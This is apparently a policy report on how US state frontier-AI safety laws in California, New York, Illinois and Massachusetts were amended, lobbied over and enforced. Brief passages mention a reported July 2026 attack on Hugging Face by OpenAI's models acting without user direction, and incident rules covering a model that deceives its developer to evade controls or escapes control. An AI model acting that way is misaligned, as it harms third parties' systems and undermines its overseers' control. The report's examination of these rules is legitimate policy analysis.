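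By 8 July, Wiener had added provisions on safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill aimed to carry out the working group's recommendations through a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. That approach largely explains why SB 53 never contained SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on risky releases.

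The change also has a reasonable policy argument behind it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. But this argument is stronger against fixed technical requirements than against a duty of reasonable care, since what counts as reasonable changes as the industry learns more.

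Lobbying may still have mattered, because it was part of the pressure on Newsom before he vetoed SB 1047. His spokesperson has denied that any one stakeholder engineers his decisions, but that could be true even if several companies and investors together influenced him. Still, Newsom's published reasons and the working group's published recommendations are enough to explain why Wiener returned with a milder bill, without assuming a hidden deal.

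### The cuts of September 2025

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the July committee strengthened the bill by adding the audit requirement over renewed objections from technology groups. The requirement was still there on 20 August, when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) said the bill imposed "reporting and auditing requirements" on large developers.

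Legislators removed the audits about two weeks later, in amendments dated 5 September. The changes were so large that the Assembly sent SB 53 back to the privacy committee for another hearing on 11 September. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, gave two witnesses on each side two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill the next day.

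For that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explained that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping audits, they:

- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations instead
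- excused false statements about risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- prevented cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

This analysis is the best available evidence that industry opposition weakened SB 53, because a legislative committee wrote it at the time and it gives a reason for the amendments. It is consistent with Winshell's report in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that the bill became weaker after technology companies lobbied.

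It is weaker evidence against any particular AI company. Its summary names no frontier developer among the bill's opponents. It lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. KQED linked to a Politico Pro report that week whose web address mentions "apparent input from OpenAI" and others, but that wording doesn't show what OpenAI asked for or whether legislators changed anything because of it.

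The signed law lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by complying with an equivalent federal standard. This provision was not in the July version, and it resembles a request OpenAI made in its August letter to Newsom. OpenAI may have prompted the idea, but legislators did not grant the much broader exemption it had requested, and developers must still publish and follow their safety frameworks.

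The working group's advice does not explain the main cuts. In July, the committee had presented audits as a way to carry out the group's recommendation to use third-party assessments. Wiener said the attorney general's power to adjust the law's coverage also came from the group's report. By removing both, legislators moved the bill further from the report it was supposed to implement.

Newsom's published objections to SB 1047 don't explain the cuts either. He had criticised a focus on the largest models, but the amendments narrowed SB 53 further, to the largest companies. He had also called for severe consequences, but the maximum fine fell by 90%. Perhaps he wanted something different in private, or Wiener feared another veto and made concessions in advance.

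Newsom also had his own reasons to want a moderate bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that his signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. A law with little industry opposition would be easier to copy. But this would explain a general preference for compromise better than the particular cuts legislators chose.

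Some September changes broadened the bill. The July version would have exempted developers with less than $100 million in revenue. The signed law requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, though it sets no fines for the smaller ones.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. The law still has a chapter of them, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can seek a court order against retaliation, and once they show that their disclosure contributed to it, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the narrower eligibility.

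Suppose an engineer who works on making models faster notices that a new model can help design a dangerous pathogen. Managing safety risks is not part of her job. If the company has broken its own framework, she can report this under an older California law that protects any employee who reports a legal violation. SB 53 explicitly preserves that right. But if the company has followed a weak framework, there may be no violation to report.

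SB 1047 would have protected her in both cases, because it covered warnings about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the employer had broken no law. The July version of SB 53 would also have covered her if the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The change matters most when the law requires little of the developer, because an employee is then most likely to see a danger that is not illegal.

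### SB 53 in operation

Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish their frameworks and report on each new frontier model. They can include these reports in the system cards that many already publish, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic published its compliance plan shortly before the law took effect. These documents let outsiders compare what companies promise, but much of what else happens under the law is not public.

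Incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of risks from internal use are all exempt from California's public records law, according to the text on AGORA. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Until then, the public cannot tell from official figures how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office does not have to review their reports.

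The attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing, so any penalty case would be public. To win a case over a broken safety commitment, the state would need to show exactly what the company had promised. It could enforce a promise to apply specific safeguards whenever a model crosses a stated threshold much more easily than a promise to consider appropriate safeguards. The law therefore gives developers some reason to write vaguer frameworks, though a company that loosens an existing one must publish the change and justify it.

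The law's definition of an incident also limits what the state learns. Nobody appears to have reported any deaths or injuries from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The three versions of California's rules would have treated it differently:

- Under SB 1047, a developer had 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.
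- The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a loss of control that damaged property or money, so the duty would have depended on what the attack cost Hugging Face.
- The signed law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would have to report the attack only if it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

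In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for stricter monitoring, which would toughen rules the company had once fought. But monitoring alone would not restore the wider reporting duty or the audits that legislators removed in 2025. A company could detect an incident and still have no duty to report it unless legislators also changed the definition of a reportable incident.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

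OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, before Newsom had decided on either bill. AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. Such standards can stop unqualified firms from selling audits or make audits easier to trust, but they do not by themselves require anyone to hire an auditor.

Accounts of SB 813 conflict on whether it makes risk assessments mandatory. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, says that the bill "mandates independent AI risk assessments", but the article does not quote the bill and appeared on Forkast, a news site that seems to use AI writers. OpenAI's description of SB 813 mentions no duty to hire an assessor, which suggests that the bill creates a supply of approved assessors without requiring developers to use them.

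If that reading is right, SB 813 and AB 1405 would not replace the audit duty that SB 53 lost. A developer confident in its model could seek an assessment and advertise a good result, but the companies whose models most need an independent check could decline to be assessed.

The bills could still make it easier to pass an audit requirement later. The July 2025 draft set a 2030 start date for audits because there were too few auditors. Clear standards and a list of approved assessors would ease that shortage, and Illinois will give auditors their first guaranteed customers in 2028. California legislators who wanted to restore the requirement would then have less reason to wait until 2030.

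Nair argues that OpenAI is building a "regulatory moat", and Kimura said much the same about its August request. Voluntary assessments would not impose costs on smaller developers, but a moat could still develop if large customers began to insist on an approved assessment, because OpenAI could afford one much more easily than a new competitor could.

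## New York: how the RAISE Act was rewritten

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a replacement for nearly all of the RAISE Act's text after both chambers of New York's legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. California's legislators, by contrast, made their late cuts to SB 53 before the final vote. Hochul proposed her own version on 9 December, and on 19 December she reached a compromise with legislators and signed the original bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

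### How chapter amendments work

New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. But that period starts only when legislators send the bill, and by tradition they wait until the governor asks for it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements that passed in June 2023. Governor Hochul waited until 22 December to request it, then vetoed it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) notes that the RAISE Act reached her only in December, about six months after it passed.

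The governor can use this time to bargain for a chapter amendment, a second bill that legislators pass after she has signed the first. A chapter amendment can correct a technical mistake or, as with the RAISE Act, repeal and replace the whole text. Hochul has asked for changes to about one in seven of the bills she receives, more than any earlier governor, so she might have wanted some changes to the RAISE Act even if nobody had lobbied her.

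The governor's power comes from the threat of a veto. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly told legislators she would veto the bill unless they replaced their text with California's. No law obliges legislators to pass the second bill once she has signed the first, but MultiState says no legislature has dared to break such a deal.

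The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, but she did not sign the amendments until 27 March. The stricter version therefore seems to have been in force for about a week, though there is no sign that the state tried to enforce it.

### What the legislature passed

The bill had already become milder before the June vote. The State Senate's first version, from March 2025, required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers. It capped fines at 5% of the developer's total computing spending on training its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones.

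By June, legislators had dropped the audits and the whistleblower section. They had also replaced maximum fines of 5% and 15% of a developer's computing spending with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a developer that had spent $200 million on computing, the maximums stayed the same. For one that had spent $2 billion, the percentages would have allowed fines of $100 million and $300 million, so the change mainly helped the largest developers.

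Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions the chapter amendment removed, but neither was in the text that passed, so Hochul's rewrite did not remove them. Bores told MultiState that New York labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section would have done.

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still required much more than disclosure. Large developers had to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and could not deploy a model that would create such a risk. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human involvement.

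This text defined "deploy" unusually broadly, to include a company's own use of a model for anything except training, testing or complying with the law. A developer that kept a dangerous model to itself would still have violated the ban by using it for ordinary work.

Even some people worried about AI risk had doubts about the bill. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, an online post, argued that it was not strictly better for safety than SB 53, partly because SB 53's casualty threshold for a disaster is half as high. The post also questioned whether the bill would apply to anyone, since it covered only models developed, deployed or operating in New York and the largest laboratories are based in California. That worry seems excessive, because those companies offer their models to New Yorkers.

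### The four versions compared

Hochul did not publish her December draft, so the second column below relies on people who read it and described it to Lapowsky and Dayen. The third column follows Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The last column follows the text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

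| Feature | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's draft, 9 December 2025 | Deal at signature, 19 December 2025 | Amendments signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | yes | no | no | no |
| Who has the main duties | developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
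| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if death is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | attorney general and the state's homeland security division | not reported | new office in the Department of Financial Services | the same office, paid for by large developers |

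### What New York lost

The biggest loss was the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Under the ban, the attorney general could have argued in court that a model was unreasonably risky even if its developer disagreed. That made it stricter than Transformer's description, which was that a company could not release a model that failed the company's own tests.

The June text also let the attorney general ask for an injunction, a court order that could have stopped a release, but the amended law mentions only fines. The attorney general may still be able to seek an injunction under other state laws, but there is no longer a ban on risky releases for a court to enforce. A developer whose tests find a serious danger can release the model anyway, as long as it publishes a summary of the results and has not promised in its safety framework to withhold such a model.

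Incident reporting also became weaker, despite the 72-hour deadline. Under the June text, developers would have had to report stolen model weights whenever the theft clearly made a disaster more likely. The amended law uses California's narrower rule, which requires a report only after the theft results in death or injury. Gounardes's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that he had written the original clause to close this loophole in California's law.

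The new wording retains one kind of early warning. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The newspaper describes the wording as covering only harm that has already happened, with a narrow exception for predicted catastrophes, but the exception in the text is for this kind of deception.

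The rewrite also removed some less visible duties. The earlier version would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show officials their safety protocols on request with almost nothing redacted. The amended law requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years but gives officials no express right to see it.

The rewrite also removed a clause covering distilled models, which developers make by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The sponsors wanted the clause to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul's draft had "let China off the hook". The complaint probably overstates the effect of the change, because the June text put duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that made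 only cheap distilled models would have been exempt anyway.

### What survived and what the deal added

Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the rule that it runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. They also won higher fines for repeat violations, although Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat maximum of $1 million.

New York made two small changes to California's wording that may also matter. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" various risks, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle them. A company could meet California's requirement with general principles, whereas New York's wording gives the attorney general more specific commitments to enforce. But Morrison Foerster treats the two states' frameworks as identical, so the difference may be small.

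The new office at the Department of Financial Services is the most important addition. It can write rules without going back to the legislature and can require developers to report or publish more than the statute does. It could plausibly use this power to require developers to report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt. It probably could not restore the release ban, because the extra powers described in the statute concern reporting and publication. The department already regulates cybersecurity at financial companies, so it has more relevant experience than a new agency would.

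Large developers must also file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must name their main owners and give contacts for the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the office does not assess whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file is fined only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of any fees it owes.

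New York also copied SB 53's requirements for transparency reports and summaries of risks from internal use, as well as its lower casualty threshold. None of these was in the June text. New York's law now also covers disasters in which a model escapes its developer's control. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, but the incident reports will stay confidential.

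Smaller frontier developers also benefited from the rewrite. They must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), but the law sets fines only for large developers. The June text would have made any developer above the $100 million spending threshold liable for fines, even if it had no revenue.

### Hochul's stated reasons

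In her signing memo, Hochul said the legislature's version would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The criticism has some merit, since the June text relied heavily on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" without defining them. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

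But Hochul could have asked legislators to define an unreasonable risk instead of deleting the ban. Her objection also does not explain why she wanted to cut the fines by at least 90%, or base coverage on revenue instead of computing costs, because the original fines and spending threshold were already specific.

Hochul gave another reason in a statement that Andrews quotes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She said that building on California's law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". This explains the rewrite much better, including the changes unrelated to vague wording. It does not explain why she preferred California's benchmark to a stricter one, but California had already enacted its law, so New York could match it without persuading anyone else to change.

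Federal politics may have strengthened the case for matching California's law. President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws while Hochul negotiated, and he signed it eight days before she signed the RAISE Act. A text that another large state had already adopted might have looked easier to defend. Phillips-Robins and Singer offer a simpler explanation, that California's approach seemed less likely to provoke an industry backlash. If they are right, industry pressure influenced Hochul even if no company asked her for a particular clause.

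### How far industry pressure explains the rewrite

AI companies and start-ups had urged major changes and suggested a text closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had concentrated their New York spending on bills like this one. Hochul's draft therefore gave an industry that was lobbying hard much of what it had asked for. Bores and Gounardes, who blamed this pressure for the changes, have an obvious interest in that explanation, but they also saw more of the talks than any outsider.

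Both sides raised money for Hochul, so the fundraising is less informative. The donations probably helped each side get her attention, but the reports do not link any donation to a change in the bill's text.

The dates make it hard to judge whether Hochul feared the super PAC that was attacking Bores, as some people think. A person who had read her draft told Lapowsky that "my gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". The earliest report of an advertisement against Bores appeared on 10 December, the day after Hochul sent the draft, so voters' reaction to the campaign cannot have prompted it. She may have feared what the group would do next, since it had announced its opposition to Bores in November. But in the ten days after she sent the draft, she moved towards the sponsors' position by accepting the 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations.

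Public opinion gave Hochul, who was running for re-election in 2026, a reason to keep the stronger June version of the bill. Transformer cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. More than 150 parents also signed a letter supporting it, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for it. But the companies cared a great deal about the bill's details, and voters may have cared too little to punish her for changing them.

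Tech:NYC's role is the strongest evidence that Hochul did not simply do what lobbyists told her. Dayen reports that a representative of the group told the *New York Times* it wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law. But Lapowsky reports that Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked, so Tech:NYC may have wanted a few large changes and received a complete replacement.

The changes also suggest that Hochul adopted a ready-made text from California rather than a list of company requests. Some of the new provisions, such as the lower casualty threshold and the reports on internal use, are stricter for developers. An AI company seems unlikely to have lobbied for these separately, but their inclusion makes sense if the provisions came as part of the California package.

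Industry lobbying still shaped New York's law, because companies had helped weaken SB 53 before Hochul copied it. For example, California had already accepted a narrower rule on reporting stolen model weights, so Hochul could adopt it without hearing a company's argument against early reporting. Legislators had about ten days to win back anything stricter, with a veto as the alternative.

The evidence suggests that industry pressure helped turn Hochul against the June version. It is less clear whether she would have signed it otherwise, because she often rewrites bills, wanted New York to match California, and cared about the state's technology economy. When news of her draft broke, her spokesperson described her as "at the forefront of the innovation economy".

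### What OpenAI contributed

OpenAI's role is harder to establish than the industry's as a whole. Lehane and Calvin both told Politico that the company had shaped New York's law through Hochul, and the result fits their accounts. The trade groups that publicly asked for a veto did not get one. OpenAI wanted large states to pass matching laws, and Hochul's first draft copied SB 53 almost exactly.

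Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) says that OpenAI "successfully influenced" the California and New York laws, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI's input helped water down both states' bills. These later reports add less than they seem to, because both came after Lehane had claimed the success himself and may partly depend on his account.

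Neither Lehane nor Calvin named a clause that OpenAI had asked Hochul to remove. Gounardes mostly blamed venture capitalists, and other companies also wanted New York to follow California. OpenAI also had little obvious reason to ask for some of the deletions. For example, one deleted clause was aimed at companies like DeepSeek, and OpenAI had warned the federal government that state rules would help Chinese competitors. That deletion looks more like a side effect of copying SB 53.

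OpenAI therefore very probably helped persuade Hochul to use California's text, and it bears some responsibility for what New York lost by using it. The evidence does not show that OpenAI was the deciding influence or that it wrote the changes. New York does not publish the details of chapter amendment negotiations, so the public cannot see what the company asked for.

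## Illinois and Massachusetts: liability, audits and independent evaluation

In 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which makes large frontier-AI developers hire outside auditors. Another bill, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from lawsuits, but it stalled. In July the Massachusetts Senate voted to go further than Illinois and have outside experts judge how dangerous the models themselves are. OpenAI supported each of the Illinois bills at some point, and it wants Massachusetts to require no more than Illinois does.

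### How the Illinois liability shield worked

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called OpenAI's support a notable shift, because the company had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Critics considered SB 3444 unusually permissive.

The liability shield applied to "critical harms", the bill's term for large-scale disasters. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. The bill covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of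 computing.

Most of the protection came from the word "recklessly". A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, but it is reckless, roughly, only if it knows about a serious risk and ignores it. Suppose an engineer misreads tests of whether a new model can help with biological weapons, the company releases the model without the right safeguards, and someone uses it to kill many people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could argue that a careful company would have checked the results. Under SB 3444, the company could have defeated that claim by pointing to the two documents on its website, unless the families proved that it had knowingly ignored the danger.

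A developer could also meet the publication requirement without following the Illinois rules, either by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked California for almost the same alternatives in August 2025. Those would have excused a company from California's own safety rules, but the Illinois alternatives would also have helped it qualify for protection from lawsuits, which could be far more valuable than the exemption.

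Anthropic and the Secure AI Project opposed SB 3444. The bill's liability shield conflicted with Anthropic's 2024 proposal that courts weigh the quality of a developer's safety plan. The shield would have given companies much less reason to write good plans, since a barely adequate protocol would have received the same protection as an excellent one.

One reasonable argument for some kind of shield is that a model may be only one of many causes of a disaster, and a single lawsuit could bankrupt a developer that had tried hard to be safe. Another is that offering protection in exchange for transparency gives companies a reason to publish. But California already required large developers to publish similar documents without shielding them from lawsuits, so Illinois had little need to offer a shield in return.

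The bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February and got no further. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* status page. That month, OpenAI told the Senate that it did not support the shield. But the bill's return to Assignments is weak evidence that senators had rejected the idea, because on the same day they also sent back SB 3312, a frontier-safety bill whose main ideas soon passed in another bill.

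### What SB 315 requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws. Its main terms are:

- **Coverage:** the audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.
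- **Safety frameworks:** large developers must publish one, and must regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- **Incidents:** developers must report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.
- **Audits:** from 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance.
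- **Penalties:** up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Most of the law's other provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill contained no private right of action, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue its developer for skipping an audit.

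The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and 0.015% for one that brings in $20 billion. If an audit costs more than $1 million, a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the first fine. But it would be openly breaking the law, the state's attorney general could sue again the following year, and the company would have to explain itself to customers.

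Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing. That is about twice their share of the population, so a developer that left all three states would lose more business than their population suggests.

### Where the audit duty came from

Illinois legislators had several frontier-AI bills to choose from. SB 3312 had the same title as the final law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* synopsis starts with provisions much like California's, including a published framework, incident reports and civil penalties, but audits are not among these opening provisions. Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705 combined rules for frontier models with rules for chatbots and child protection, and it included third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to the *HB4705*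 synopsis.

Illinois numbers its bills in the order legislators file them, so they probably filed SB 315 about a year before SB 3312 and amended it later to add the frontier-AI text. The audit duty may have come from Didech's bill or from negotiations over SB 315, and it is not clear who asked for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill with the audit duty included, but that does not prove that either company proposed it.

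The House passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May, and Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who supported the bill, compared the AI industry to the "Wild Wild West" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*). The unanimous vote suggests that the bill had more support in the House than it needed, so it might have passed even if one of the two companies had stayed silent.

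Trade groups objected to the bill over liability, standards and its effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a news aggregator's summary. The Chamber of Progress, which had also called for a veto in New York, objected that the law would rely on untested auditors.

That criticism is partly right. No state had required such audits before, and a California committee thought in 2025 that the auditing industry would need until 2030 to grow. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit requirement. But auditors will remain untested until companies have to hire them. Much of a compliance audit is also fairly ordinary work, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and sent its reports on time. Judging whether those tests were any good takes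 rarer skills, so the objection is stronger against the Massachusetts proposal than against SB 315.

### Do industry-backed laws only get weaker?

Illinois shows that laws do not always get weaker when AI companies support them. The state enacted the audit requirements that legislators in California and New York had dropped. Two leading developers supported the Illinois law, which did not include the liability shield that one of them had wanted.

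The law's audit requirement adds less than it may seem to, because the developer still decides what to promise in its framework. The companies therefore supported stricter checks on their existing duties without accepting much tighter limits on what they can build or release.

The companies' support may also change before anyone tests it. The audit duty requires little of them until 2028, and before then they could ask Illinois for looser terms or ask Congress to override the law. Better evidence of their support will come when a large developer has to respond to an auditor's report that it broke its commitments.

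In May, OpenAI endorsed audits and gave up the shield. This doesn't show that it struck a bargain, because it could have had other reasons for both. The shield was unpopular and unlikely to pass, and supporting it while claiming to favour accountability would have been awkward.

### How the Massachusetts bill became stricter

Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold had proposed frontier-AI rules before the Senate's economic development bill. His *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* would have required developers of the largest models to internally assess their models' capability for harm, and would have required a kill switch for the riskiest models.

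The version of the economic development bill that came out of the Massachusetts Senate Ways and Means Committee in July 2026 was milder. It required large developers to adopt safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue those that broke the rules. It did not require third-party auditors, but it set up a commission to consider whether to do so, according to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*.

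On 23 July the Senate adopted a floor amendment from Senator Rush that required both audits and independent evaluations, and it passed the bill the same day. California's legislators, by contrast, had removed an audit requirement from SB 53.

The amendment's rules on risk reports and on what evaluators can see and publish closely resemble Anthropic's June framework. Anthropic may have influenced the text, although an advocacy group could have shaped both documents. If Anthropic did influence the amendment, its lobbying made the bill stricter.

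The amendment is less demanding in its definition of a covered employee, which matters for the whistleblower protections and is as narrow as the one in SB 53.

### Compliance audits and independent risk evaluations

The amendment adopted by the Massachusetts Senate includes both kinds of outside check, so it is a good way to see how they differ:

| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
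|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the developer follow its framework and make the required disclosures? | Does the developer follow its framework and make the required disclosures? | How dangerous are the models? |
| Frequency | yearly | yearly | at least every 120 days |
| Start date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
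| Who publishes the report | the developer, with redactions | the developer, with redactions | the outside evaluator, with redactions |

Suppose a developer's framework promises to give each new model a 200-question biology test, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. A new model scores 70%, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. A compliance auditor would confirm the score from the test records and find that the developer had kept its promise.

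An independent evaluator would instead start by testing the model. The evaluator might give the model search tools and more time, and find that it can solve practical laboratory problems that the 200 questions didn't cover. The evaluator could then report that the developer's test underestimates the danger, even though the developer followed its framework perfectly.

The amendment requires developers to publish a risk report, so that the public can see the claims an evaluator disagrees with. The report must give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. It must cover models available to customers and any materially more capable models used only inside the company. The evaluator must say whether it disagrees with any of the report's claims and whether the developer's redactions were justified. It must also assess whether the models can automate AI research, and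 whether this makes other risks greater or harder to monitor.

Evaluators must be independent of the developer, certify this to the attorney general, and disclose their other recent work for the company. If no other funding exists, the developer can choose and pay them. The payment cannot depend on the results, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The amendment tries to reduce this problem by having the attorney general set qualification standards and look into licensing. The attorney general must also provide or arrange other funding if the legislature makes money available, and may publish ratings of the evaluators.

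The schedule probably requires more than three evaluations a year. Developers must update their risk reports at least every 180 days and hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each one, and evaluations can be no more than 120 days apart. If a company published reports on 1 March and 28 August, an evaluation at the end of March would come at least 150 days before the second report. The company would therefore need another evaluation in between, making about four a year. It would need only three if it updated its risk report every 120 days. A final version of the law could avoid this by giving both duties the same timetable.

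### The car inspection comparison

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

The comparison helpfully shows that an evaluation goes deeper into how the product works, but it also makes the Illinois audit seem stronger than it is. A car inspector checks each car against government rules that are the same for every manufacturer. An Illinois auditor partly checks a developer against rules the developer wrote, as though each carmaker could decide how well its brakes had to work.

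The engine comparison is also misleading in one way. Nobody can drive a car while its engine is in pieces, but Massachusetts would not make a developer withdraw a model during an evaluation. The amendment also does not require an evaluator's approval before a model's release, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models, which could protect people from the dangers that worry legislators. The proposal would not directly delay a release, but it could do so indirectly, because the experts working on a launch would also have to answer the evaluators' questions, and a company might hold back a model to avoid a critical public report. A delay would be harmful if the model was mainly useful for defence, but it could be valuable if the model was also good at breaking into computers.

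A stronger objection is that there may not be enough qualified evaluators. Anthropic itself calls the discipline young. If only a few organisations can do the work and every large developer needs them several times a year, some evaluations will probably be superficial. The amendment gives the attorney general up to a year to develop standards for evaluators, but developers could have to hire evaluators before those standards exist. California's bills on auditors and assessors could help increase the supply of evaluators.

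A public evaluation could put pressure on a developer even if it couldn't stop a release. Customers could ask about it, and injured people might use it in an ordinary negligence case to argue that the company knew about a danger. That pressure may be another reason for some companies to prefer the Illinois audit.

### Who supports the Massachusetts proposal

Ryan reported that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Safety groups also support it, while Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, a summary of reporting by The Information. Google's reasons are less well documented than OpenAI's.

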